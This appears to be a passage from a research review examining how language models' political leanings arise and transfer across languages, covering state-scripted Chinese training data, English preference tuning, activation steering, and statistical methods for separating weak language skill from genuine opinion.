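About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, while the share for documents about football and the weather was close to the overall rate. Official wording would therefore appear often in the text from which a model learns about Chinese politics.

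Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a state article. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a developer who removed all those sites would still keep most of the official wording. The 1.64% figure probably underestimates the state's influence, since it leaves out most state-run news and cannot count the criticism that censors removed.

Waight and colleagues also looked for traces of official text in the output of commercial models. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced the rest almost exactly. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

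The models completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often than state phrases, even though the common phrases were easier to guess. The first ten words had only one continuation in the data for 44% of the common phrases, compared with about 6% of the state phrases. The training data therefore very probably included the official text. But a model can memorise a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government that wrote it, so the researchers also needed an experiment to test for that effect.

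### Three kinds of Chinese text

For the experiment, Waight and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had learned from very little Chinese text, further training on one of three collections:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without any that resembled state-coordinated media

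The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each copy then received the same instruction tuning, almost entirely in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the instruction tuning.

After 6,400 scripted examples, the new model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three collections made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", illustrate the difference:

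| Further training | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The answers to some questions did not follow this order. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, the answer from the model trained on web pages praised a "multi-party system", while the answer from the one trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules and government interference.

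Ordinary web pages had less effect than news, so learning Chinese text alone does not seem to explain the shift. The two kinds of news were matched by topic but still differed in their effects, which suggests that subject matter is not the explanation either. However, the topics were as broad as "business and finance", so the scripted articles could still have covered more flattering subjects.

The comparison may also understate the effect of press control, because the unscripted articles came from state-controlled newspapers too, and the ordinary web pages came mostly from a censored internet. Chinese text that no government had influenced would be a better baseline, but it would be hard to find.

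The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. But the new text came near the end of training, when examples tend to affect a model more. In a commercial model, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other words. The effect also weakened when the researchers translated the instruction-tuning examples into Chinese, so a developer's later training can offset some of what a model learned from state news.

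Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it publishes a lot of text with consistent wording, in a language that has little other training text and few speakers elsewhere. If they are right, press freedom and the amount of training text could together help explain the differences between languages. A government that controls the press could affect a model more easily in a language with little training text, because there would be less independent writing to dilute its message.

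### From Chinese to Japanese

The scripted news also affected answers in languages that were not in the added text. Waight and colleagues asked the same questions about China in seven other languages or scripts. The shift was largest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. English answers also became somewhat more favourable.

This order follows the number of tokens that each shares with Simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. For instance, the word for China is 中国 in both Simplified Chinese and Japanese. A Japanese question containing this word shares tokens with the Chinese articles, so the model can apply some of what it learned from them.

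Language family does not explain the spread to Japanese, because Japanese and Chinese have no known common ancestor. The strong effect in Traditional Chinese doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because Traditional Chinese is another way of writing the same language. Vietnamese is more informative because it has borrowed many words from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet. It shifted less than Japanese did, which suggests that borrowed vocabulary spreads the effect less without shared characters.

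The experiment did not include a relative of Chinese with a different script, such as Burmese, so it can't rule out that language family matters as well. Hindi and Urdu would make a good test because they are closely related, but Urdu, like Persian, uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi does not. If shared characters matter most, training on Urdu news should affect answers in Persian more than answers in Hindi.

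### Political opinions taught in English

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, ran an experiment in the opposite direction, from English to other languages. They first tested 15 instruction-tuned models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using the 239 European voting-advice statements that Ceron and colleagues had collected. Rewordings and repeated sampling produced 516,240 answers per model in each language.

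Only six models passed at least half of the stability tests on average: Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Command R 35B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Size did not determine which models did, since Phi-3.5 has about 3 billion parameters and Phi-3, which fell short, has 14 billion.

Before any extra training, the models' overall left–right positions did not differ significantly between English and the other four languages. Some individual issues did show differences. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian supported environmental protection more than English answers did.

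Differences between models were larger, but they did not clearly follow model size. Mixtral leaned furthest left. The paper is inconsistent about which model leaned least to the left. It describes Llama 3.1 8B as the only model without a left-wing lean on average in one passage, but describes the much larger Command R as the least left-leaning in another.

Gurgurov and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that languages barely differ. In their Political Compass data for Llama 3.1 8B, four of the ten pairs among these same five languages have significantly different social scores. The disagreement is probably partly statistical, because answers vary much more across the statements that Weeber and colleagues compared than across the 11 wordings that Gurgurov and colleagues compared. Weeber and colleagues could therefore have missed a small gap.

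Similar answers in five languages could also be a coincidence, since a model might have learned left-leaning opinions separately from English, French and German text. To test this, Weeber and colleagues changed the models' opinions in English and checked whether the answers in the other languages also changed. If the models had a separate set of opinions for each language, only the English answers should have changed.

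The researchers selected 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing sentences from party manifestos in seven English-speaking countries. They used each sentence twice, with the answer options in a different order each time, which made 20,000 training examples. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation, a method that takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request and adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred one relatively more likely. For the left-wing version, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing sentences and disagree with right-wing ones. Since only half the preferred answers expressed agreement, the models could not succeed by learning to agree with everything.

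The researchers trained left-wing and right-wing versions of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. On most issues, the answers moved in the intended direction in all five languages, and they moved further to the right than to the left because both models had started on the left. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages, and the right-wing Llama showed one, on the welfare state.

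The training also affected what the models wrote outside the questionnaire. When the researchers asked for short opinion pieces, the right-wing versions wrote the least left-leaning texts on nearly every issue, though most of those texts still leaned left.

The paper shows the shifts in charts but does not give the percentage of the English change that carried over. The lack of significant differences is also limited evidence that the transfer was complete, because some issues have few statements. Migration, for example, has only 16. The transfer was clearly substantial, but it could have been somewhat incomplete.

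The trained models also gave fewer usable answers, especially outside English:

| Language | Usable answers before training | Usable answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| French | 98.1% | 86.5% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% |

The first column averages all six models and the second only the trained versions, so training may not explain the whole drop. One possible explanation is that the models started replying in English to questions in other languages.

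This experiment barely tests the effect of size, because Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B are both small and come from different developers. After training, Phi-3.5, the smaller model, gave slightly more uniform answers across languages, but other differences between the two models could easily explain this.

The experiment cannot show whether opinions would spread equally well to non-Western languages. All five languages are Indo-European, use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text, and any of these features could have helped opinions spread. Weeber and colleagues mention two related studies that included non-Western languages. One used English examples to reduce social bias and toxic language, and the other trained models in Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian and measured changes in cultural values. The two studies found no systematic difference between Western and non-Western languages,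 but they did not test political opinions.

### Steering a model as it answers

Researchers can also shift a model's answers without retraining it. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds other numbers to them while the model answers. If steering based on English text also shifts the model's answers in Turkish, the model probably uses some of the same internal features in both languages.

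Gurgurov and colleagues ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the output of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. A simple classifier using the output of a single head could distinguish the liberal texts from the conservative ones with up to 90% accuracy. The researchers then steered the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total.

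For each head, they took the average activations for liberal texts, μ(lib), and for conservative texts, μ(con). The liberal direction is the difference between them, divided by its length:

v = (μ(lib) − μ(con)) / ‖μ(lib) − μ(con)‖

While the model answered, the researchers added α × σ × v to the head's output, where σ is how much the activations normally vary along v and α sets the strength. Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for liberal texts and (0, −3) for conservative ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). With σ = 0.1 and α = 25, steering would add (1.5, 2.0). To make the model more conservative, they subtracted α × σ × v instead.

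In English, this moved the Political Compass positions towards the intended side with all 11 wordings of the instruction. The same English-based directions also shifted the answers in French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish. Gurgurov and colleagues published the positions before and after steering only as charts, but they did publish how many of the 62 answers were unusable at α = 25:

| Language | No steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
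|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

More than half of the Turkish answers became unusable when the researchers steered towards the liberal side, so the steered position on the compass is not comparable with the original one. An α of 25 is a very strong push, since it moves each head by 25 times its normal variation. How well Llama supports a language does not fully explain the damage. Slovenian answers remained almost as usable as English ones, even though Slovenian, unlike French, is not one of Llama's eight official languages.

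### A shared direction for 32 languages

*Bias Beyond Borders* describes a steering method for many languages at once. A direction calculated from English may not have the same meaning in another language's activations, so the method first rotates each language's activations to align them with the English ones. It then calculates a single direction, pointing from politically biased text to neutral text, and applies it in every language.

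The strength of the push depends on how certain the model is about its next token:

γ = γ(max) × (1 − u)

The uncertainty *u* runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when all options are equally likely. At *u* = 0.4, the push has 60% of its maximum strength. This is meant to correct confident, one-sided answers most and leave balanced ones mostly alone. The formulas printed in the paper would push the model away from neutral text, presumably because of a sign error.

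After steering, the average distance from zero across the 32 languages fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The number of languages whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero fell from 14 to 7. The table shows some of the scores:

| Language | Before | After | Share of the score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 | 31% |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 | 32% |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 | 33% |
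| Chinese | −0.55 | −0.18 | 33% |
| Russian | −0.25 | −0.09 | 37% |
| Urdu | +0.59 | +0.22 | 37% |
| Xhosa | +2.02 | +0.73 | 36% |
| Zulu | +2.62 | +0.90 | 34% |

Scores in every language shrank to between 31% and 44% of their original values, and none changed sign. Portuguese and Zulu remained at opposite ends of the range, but the gap between them fell by about two-thirds, from 5.1 to 1.7 points. The model became more consistent across languages on this measure only because all the scores moved closer to zero.

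The shared direction seems more likely to have made the answers less opinionated than to have pushed them along a left–right axis. Moving every language to the right would have brought Portuguese closer to zero and taken Zulu further away. The confidence interval for English also narrowed from 2.0 to 1.1 points, which suggests that the scores for individual statements moved closer together. Moving them all to the right by the same amount would have left the width unchanged.

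A developer may want less opinionated answers, but vague answers could also score as neutral, because the scores depend on how confidently a classifier labels each answer. Vague answers could also do well on length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, which make up the paper's quality measure. Human readers could better judge whether the steered model still answers the question.

### What a shared direction can show

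A direction that works in several languages is evidence that the model represents some political contrast similarly in each of them, but its positions may still differ between languages. For example, a model could use the same left–right direction for English and Turkish but give answers that are further right in Turkish.

Successfully steering a model's opinions doesn't show where they came from. A direction shared between languages could come from English text, from similar arguments in many languages, or from instruction tuning. It also might not be purely political, because a direction that only changes the model's tendency to agree could look ideological on the Political Compass Test. Steering the model equally hard in a random direction would help check this.

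Neither steering study compares small and large versions of a model. Gurgurov and colleagues steered only an 8B model, and *Bias Beyond Borders* used two 7B models. It is therefore unknown whether political directions become more similar across languages as models grow.

### Two routes for political opinions

Together, the training experiments suggest two ways opinions enter a model. Training on text in one language can shift the model's answers mostly in that language, and to some extent in languages that share its written characters. Later tuning in English can shift answers in several languages at once.

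This would help explain why the audits of governments and the left–right tests give different results. A model may keep much of the difference between Chinese and English texts about China's government. But developers tune one model for all its users, so if that tuning favours left-wing answers, the lean could appear in many languages, including ones with little tuning data. English opinions can also reach other languages through translation, as may have happened with Aya's training data.

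The evidence for each route is stronger than the evidence that the two routes differ. Waight and colleagues added Chinese news and asked about one country, while Weeber and colleagues rewarded opinions in English and asked about many policies. The languages in the first experiment were also much less alike. The results could differ because of the stage of training, the subject or how similar the languages were.

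Researchers could make a better comparison by teaching one model the same opinions in two ways, as ordinary text and as preferred answers, each in both English and Chinese. If the stage of training matters most, the preferred answers should affect the model's opinions in all languages, whichever language the answers are written in. If English has a special role, opinions taught in English should spread further than those taught in Chinese.

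Repeating this with several sizes of one model would also show whether opinions spread more or less between languages as models get larger. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues with three sizes of Pythia did not cover this.

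## Could weaker language skill alone produce both patterns?

Bias may look stronger in larger models and in Western languages partly because models answer less randomly when they understand a question well. Random answers make a lean look weaker and reduce consistency across languages. Randomness could explain much of the size effect in some studies, but it can't produce opposite leans in different languages.

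### How random answers hide a lean

Suppose a model has a stable political view *b* on a scale where zero is neutral. It answers from that view with probability *q* and otherwise picks an answer at random, which averages out to zero. Then

measured lean = *q* × *b*

Now suppose the model answers yes/no questions in two languages and has the same view in both, but answers from it with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂. Both answers come from the view with probability *q*₁*q*₂, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is random, so they match half the time:

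agreement = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁*q*₂) / 2

The three models below are invented, and all have the same view, *b* = −2.

| Model | *q* in English | *q* in Arabic | Lean in English | Lean in Arabic | Same answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 62.5% |
| Small, good at English | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.8 | −1.0 | 72.5% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 90.5% |

The three models have identical opinions, but the large one looks more biased and more consistent than the first small one, and the second small one looks more biased in English than in Arabic.

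The assumption that random answers average zero is reasonable for the main tests. On the Political Compass Test, choosing among the four answers at random gives an average position of about (0.03, 0.00), calculated from the four scores a model can get by giving the same answer to every question. On the Wahl-O-Mat, random answers match every party about equally well. In the name-swapping experiment, random labels would be unrelated to a politician's party.

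### Accuracy in English and Arabic

If random answers explain the weaker bias in Arabic, models should also be less accurate in Arabic. Elbouanani and colleagues measured the accuracy of four models on their 450 sentences with the original names. The table shows each F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, next to the number of significant differences between political groups.

| Model | F1, English | F1, Arabic | Differences, English | Differences, Arabic |
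|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.53 | 19 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 12 | not published |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 22 | 14 |

The explanation fits Mistral fairly well, but not Qwen. A random guess among three equally common labels is right a third of the time, so Qwen's scores correspond to a *q* of roughly 0.54 in English and 0.43 in Arabic. Its bias in Arabic should then be about 80% as strong as in English, and a reduction of that size is very unlikely to make all 17 differences disappear.

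Llama 3 8B is an even clearer exception. It was at least as accurate in Arabic as in English, but the paper reports no significant bias against far-right politicians in Arabic.

Another possible reason is that small models don't recognise many of the politicians' names in Arabic script. A model that understood the sentence but didn't recognise the name would treat it like one of the invented names, so it would be accurate and show little bias. This would still be a lack of knowledge in one language, but the model wouldn't be answering at random.

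Accuracy could explain more of the difference between sizes. Llama's accuracy in English rises from 0.59 to 0.73 with model size, which by the same calculation would make an unchanged bias look about 1.5 times as strong.

These scores also depend on the prompt. Llama 3 8B scored 0.38 in English with no labelled examples and 0.66 with six. A value of *q* therefore describes how a model performs on one test in one language, not its general language skill.

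### Do larger models answer more reliably?

The reliability tests by Ceron and colleagues give a more direct estimate of *q*. The table uses Cohen's κ to show how closely the models' and six students' answers to 50 statements matched their answers to a paraphrase and a negated version of each statement. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement and −1 means perfect disagreement, so an ideal respondent would score 1 on paraphrases and −1 on negations.

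| Respondent | Paraphrases | Negations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 |

If a model's views are evenly split between yes and no, κ for paraphrases equals *q*². *q* is therefore 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.94 for the 70B model, so random answers alone would make the larger model's lean look 1.3 times as strong as the smaller model's.

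In the German study by Exler and colleagues, the lean of Llama 2 in English rose from 14.8 to 21.5 between the same two sizes. Random answers alone would account for a rise to 19.4, and the remaining two points are less than the effect of reversing one answer. Most of the size effect in English could therefore come from random answers. The German result is harder to explain this way, because the lean rose from 8.0 to 16.9, well above the predicted 10.5. However, Ceron and colleagues tested only English statements, and the 7B model may be less reliable in German.

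The negations show that the answers are not simply a mixture of stable views and random choices. If they were, the 70B model should have scored −0.89 on negations. It scored only −0.36, so it must often have given the same answer to a statement and its opposite. This could happen if the model tends to agree with statements or reacts to the topic instead of the claim.

Newer studies have found mixed results on whether larger models are more reliable. Chen and Elderson Nosti found that small models sometimes reversed their votes on parliamentary motions when the wording changed, while the votes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were very stable. The models' overall political patterns stayed the same.

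In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found no steady improvement in three of four model families. They collected posts by politicians from 23 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and asked the models five differently worded multiple-choice questions about each post. The table shows how often the answers agreed.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
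|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.4% (1B) | 36.9% (3B) | 62.0% (8B) |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 22.6% (1.5B) | 40.5% (7B) | 46.5% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4% (1B) | 64.2% (4B) | 49.9% (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.8% (3B) | 70.8% (7B) | 54.5% (14B) |

Leaving out "neutral" and "not sure" answers did not produce a steady improvement either, except in the DeepSeek models. The largest model tested has 14 billion parameters, so reliability could still rise between 14B and 70B. Many posts were also ambiguous without their context, so inconsistent answers are more understandable.

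Models' reliability differs little between Western languages. Weeber and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each prompt and checked whether they clearly favoured one side. For their six most reliable models, the answers did so on 94% of prompts in English and Spanish, 93% in French, 92% in Italian and 91% in German. Random answers would therefore produce only small differences between these languages, and they found few differences.

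### When random answers increase bias

Random answers pull a score towards the middle of the scale, but the middle isn't always the neutral reference. If the reference is public opinion and 90% of people agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" half the time is 40 points below it.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) measured bias against a reference of this kind. They showed a model a Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 policy questions and asked it to predict that politician's answer to another one. They repeated this for other members and for seven target questions. They defined bias as the difference between the average predicted probability of a yes and the actual share of politicians who said yes.

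| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | Correct predictions | Average size of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 64.1% | 28.7 points |
| 70B | 83.9% | 9.4 points |
| 405B | 88.8% | 5.0 points |

Here the larger models were less biased, probably because they made better use of the 60 answers. This doesn't contradict the questionnaire studies, which had models give their own answers rather than predict a politician's.

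The study also shows why researchers should report accuracy and bias separately. Suppose half the politicians agree with a statement, and a model always gives the wrong answer a probability of 51%. All its predictions are wrong, but its average predicted probability of agreement is still about 50%, so it has almost no measured bias.

### Neutral answers and refusals

Neutral answers also move a score towards zero, but unlike random answers, they can be consistent. If a model answers every question neutrally in both English and Arabic, it shows no lean and its answers match across the two languages. A weak but consistent lean therefore suggests that the model is avoiding taking sides more than misunderstanding the questions.

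Models sometimes avoid questions more often in a stronger language than in a weaker one. Llama 2 7B was mostly neutral in English but not in German, and Rettenberger and colleagues suggest that safety training might explain the difference. Osman and colleagues found that neutral answers were more common after instruction tuning in all three model families they checked. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, the share rose from 3% to 22%.

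Refusals can also depend on the topic. Barmettler reports that Urman and Makhortykh found Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Poor Russian seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. In Barmettler's own referendum test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, had a 98% refusal rate in German, although this includes long and unclear answers.

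### Default answers can add a lean

A model that doesn't understand a question may fall back on the same answer every time instead of choosing at random. If that default answer has an average score of *d*, then

measured lean = *q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *d*

On the social axis of the Political Compass Test, with *b* = −2 and *q* = 0.5, random answers would give a score of −1.0. If the model defaulted to "strongly disagree" (*d* = −4.36), the score would be −3.2, making the model look more libertarian than it is. If it defaulted to "strongly agree" (*d* = +4.36), the score would be +1.2, and the measured lean would switch from libertarian to authoritarian. Weak language skill can therefore weaken, strengthen or reverse a measured lean. If the model has the same default in two languages, its lean can also look consistent across them.

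People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for it in GPT-4o and four models from 8B to 70B, using questions about legal texts. Braun asked the models to choose between two options, such as "valid" and "void", then turned the choice into a yes/no question. In English, all five models moved away from agreement. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the second option for 37% of the texts but answered "no" to 63% of the yes/no questions.

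The counts fit a tendency to reject statements better than they fit Braun's conclusion that the models have a bias towards the word "no". When the question was "Do you disagree?", a "no" meant accepting the statement. Based on its original choices, GPT-4o should have answered "no" 63% of the time, but it did so only 43% of the time. The other four models also said "no" less often than their original choices implied. A preference for the first option in the original question could produce the same pattern, because that option always later became "yes".

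The models' default answers were different in German. When Braun asked whether models agreed, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 89% of the statements, up from 41% in the original version, while Gemma 2 27B rejected 20%, down from 45%. If models behave this way on political questions too, changing the language could shift a model's score without any change in its political leaning.

Political tests have found defaults toward both agreement and disagreement. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never consistently opposed the posts of any political group in the five countries for which Osman and colleagues published results. The base version of OLMo 7B answered "no" to every question from Haller and colleagues, but stopped doing so when they gave it fewer examples. Large commercial models can have defaults too. Barmettler found that Grok voted no on 91% of progressive Swiss proposals and 94% of conservative ones.

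The classifier in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* can also make a political lean look weaker, because it multiplies each rating by its own confidence. A "strongly agree" counts as 9 points at 90% confidence but 5 at 50%, so answers in Balochi can look milder than answers in English if the classifier is less confident in Balochi.

### Results that random answers cannot explain

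Weaker language skill alone does not explain why the gap between Chinese and English answers about China is wider in stronger models. If a model's underlying answer were the same in both languages, the gap would be (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *b*, which shrinks to zero as the model masters both. A gap that persists in strong models must therefore come from different underlying answers in the two languages. Better skill could still help explain why the gap widened, because less random answers show more of an existing difference.

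Random answers also can't reverse a lean, since multiplying *b* by a probability never changes the sign of *b*. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Arabic scores −1.55 (95% confidence interval −2.43 to −0.60) and Amharic, a related language, scores +1.18 (0.12 to 2.22). Neither interval includes zero. But a tendency to agree in Amharic could have produced the opposite lean, given the doubts about how the study scored agreement. So the opposite leans rule out random answers as the only cause, but they don't rule out weak language skill.

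Portuguese and Spanish are a better test because models are trained on plenty of text in both. For random answers to explain the scores of −2.49 in Portuguese and −0.03 in Spanish, the model's answers would have to reflect its political leaning only about 1% as often in Spanish as in Portuguese. Even at the ends of both confidence intervals that most favour this explanation, the figure would be about 60%, still a large difference between two well-supported languages.

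Independent random errors would also differ from model to model, so they could not produce the pattern shared by the 11 models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested. Translation errors could produce that shared pattern.

### How to separate skill from opinion

Researchers could start by giving each model every statement in an original and a reversed version. Let *x* be the average answer to the original statements and *y* the average answer to the reversed ones, with +1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing. Then

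opinion = (*x* − *y*) / 2

default = (*x* + *y*) / 2

If a model agrees with 80% of the original statements and 60% of the reversed ones, *x* is 0.6 and *y* is 0.2. Its opinion score is 0.2 and its tendency to agree is 0.4. For a left–right score, the original statements should all favour the same side.

The next step is to estimate *q* from paraphrases in the same language. If a model without a default gives matching answers to a share *a* of them, then

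*q* = √(2*a* − 1)

Dividing the measured lean by *q* recovers the underlying view. In the invented example, 62.5% agreement gives *q* = 0.5, and −1.0 / 0.5 = −2. With 90.5% agreement, *q* is 0.9, and −1.8 / 0.9 is also −2.

This correction cannot distinguish confusion from ambivalence, so researchers also need a test of understanding. They could have the model play a left-wing and a right-wing person in each language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used political roles in 14 languages and found that changing the language often moved positions by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the roles in the same order. Random answers would pull all the roles towards the centre. If the left-wing and right-wing roles were 8 points apart in English and 6 in Turkish, weaker language skill alone should make the model's own lean about a quarter weaker in Turkish. A larger drop would suggest a difference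 in opinion.

Some of the material for such an experiment already exists. Native speakers wrote Ceron and colleagues' reversed statements in the original languages, including Hungarian, which is not Indo-European. Researchers could give the original and reversed statements to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. If the two models' corrected leans were the same, language skill would explain the apparent effect of size. If the 70B model still leaned further left, the models would differ in opinion as well as skill.
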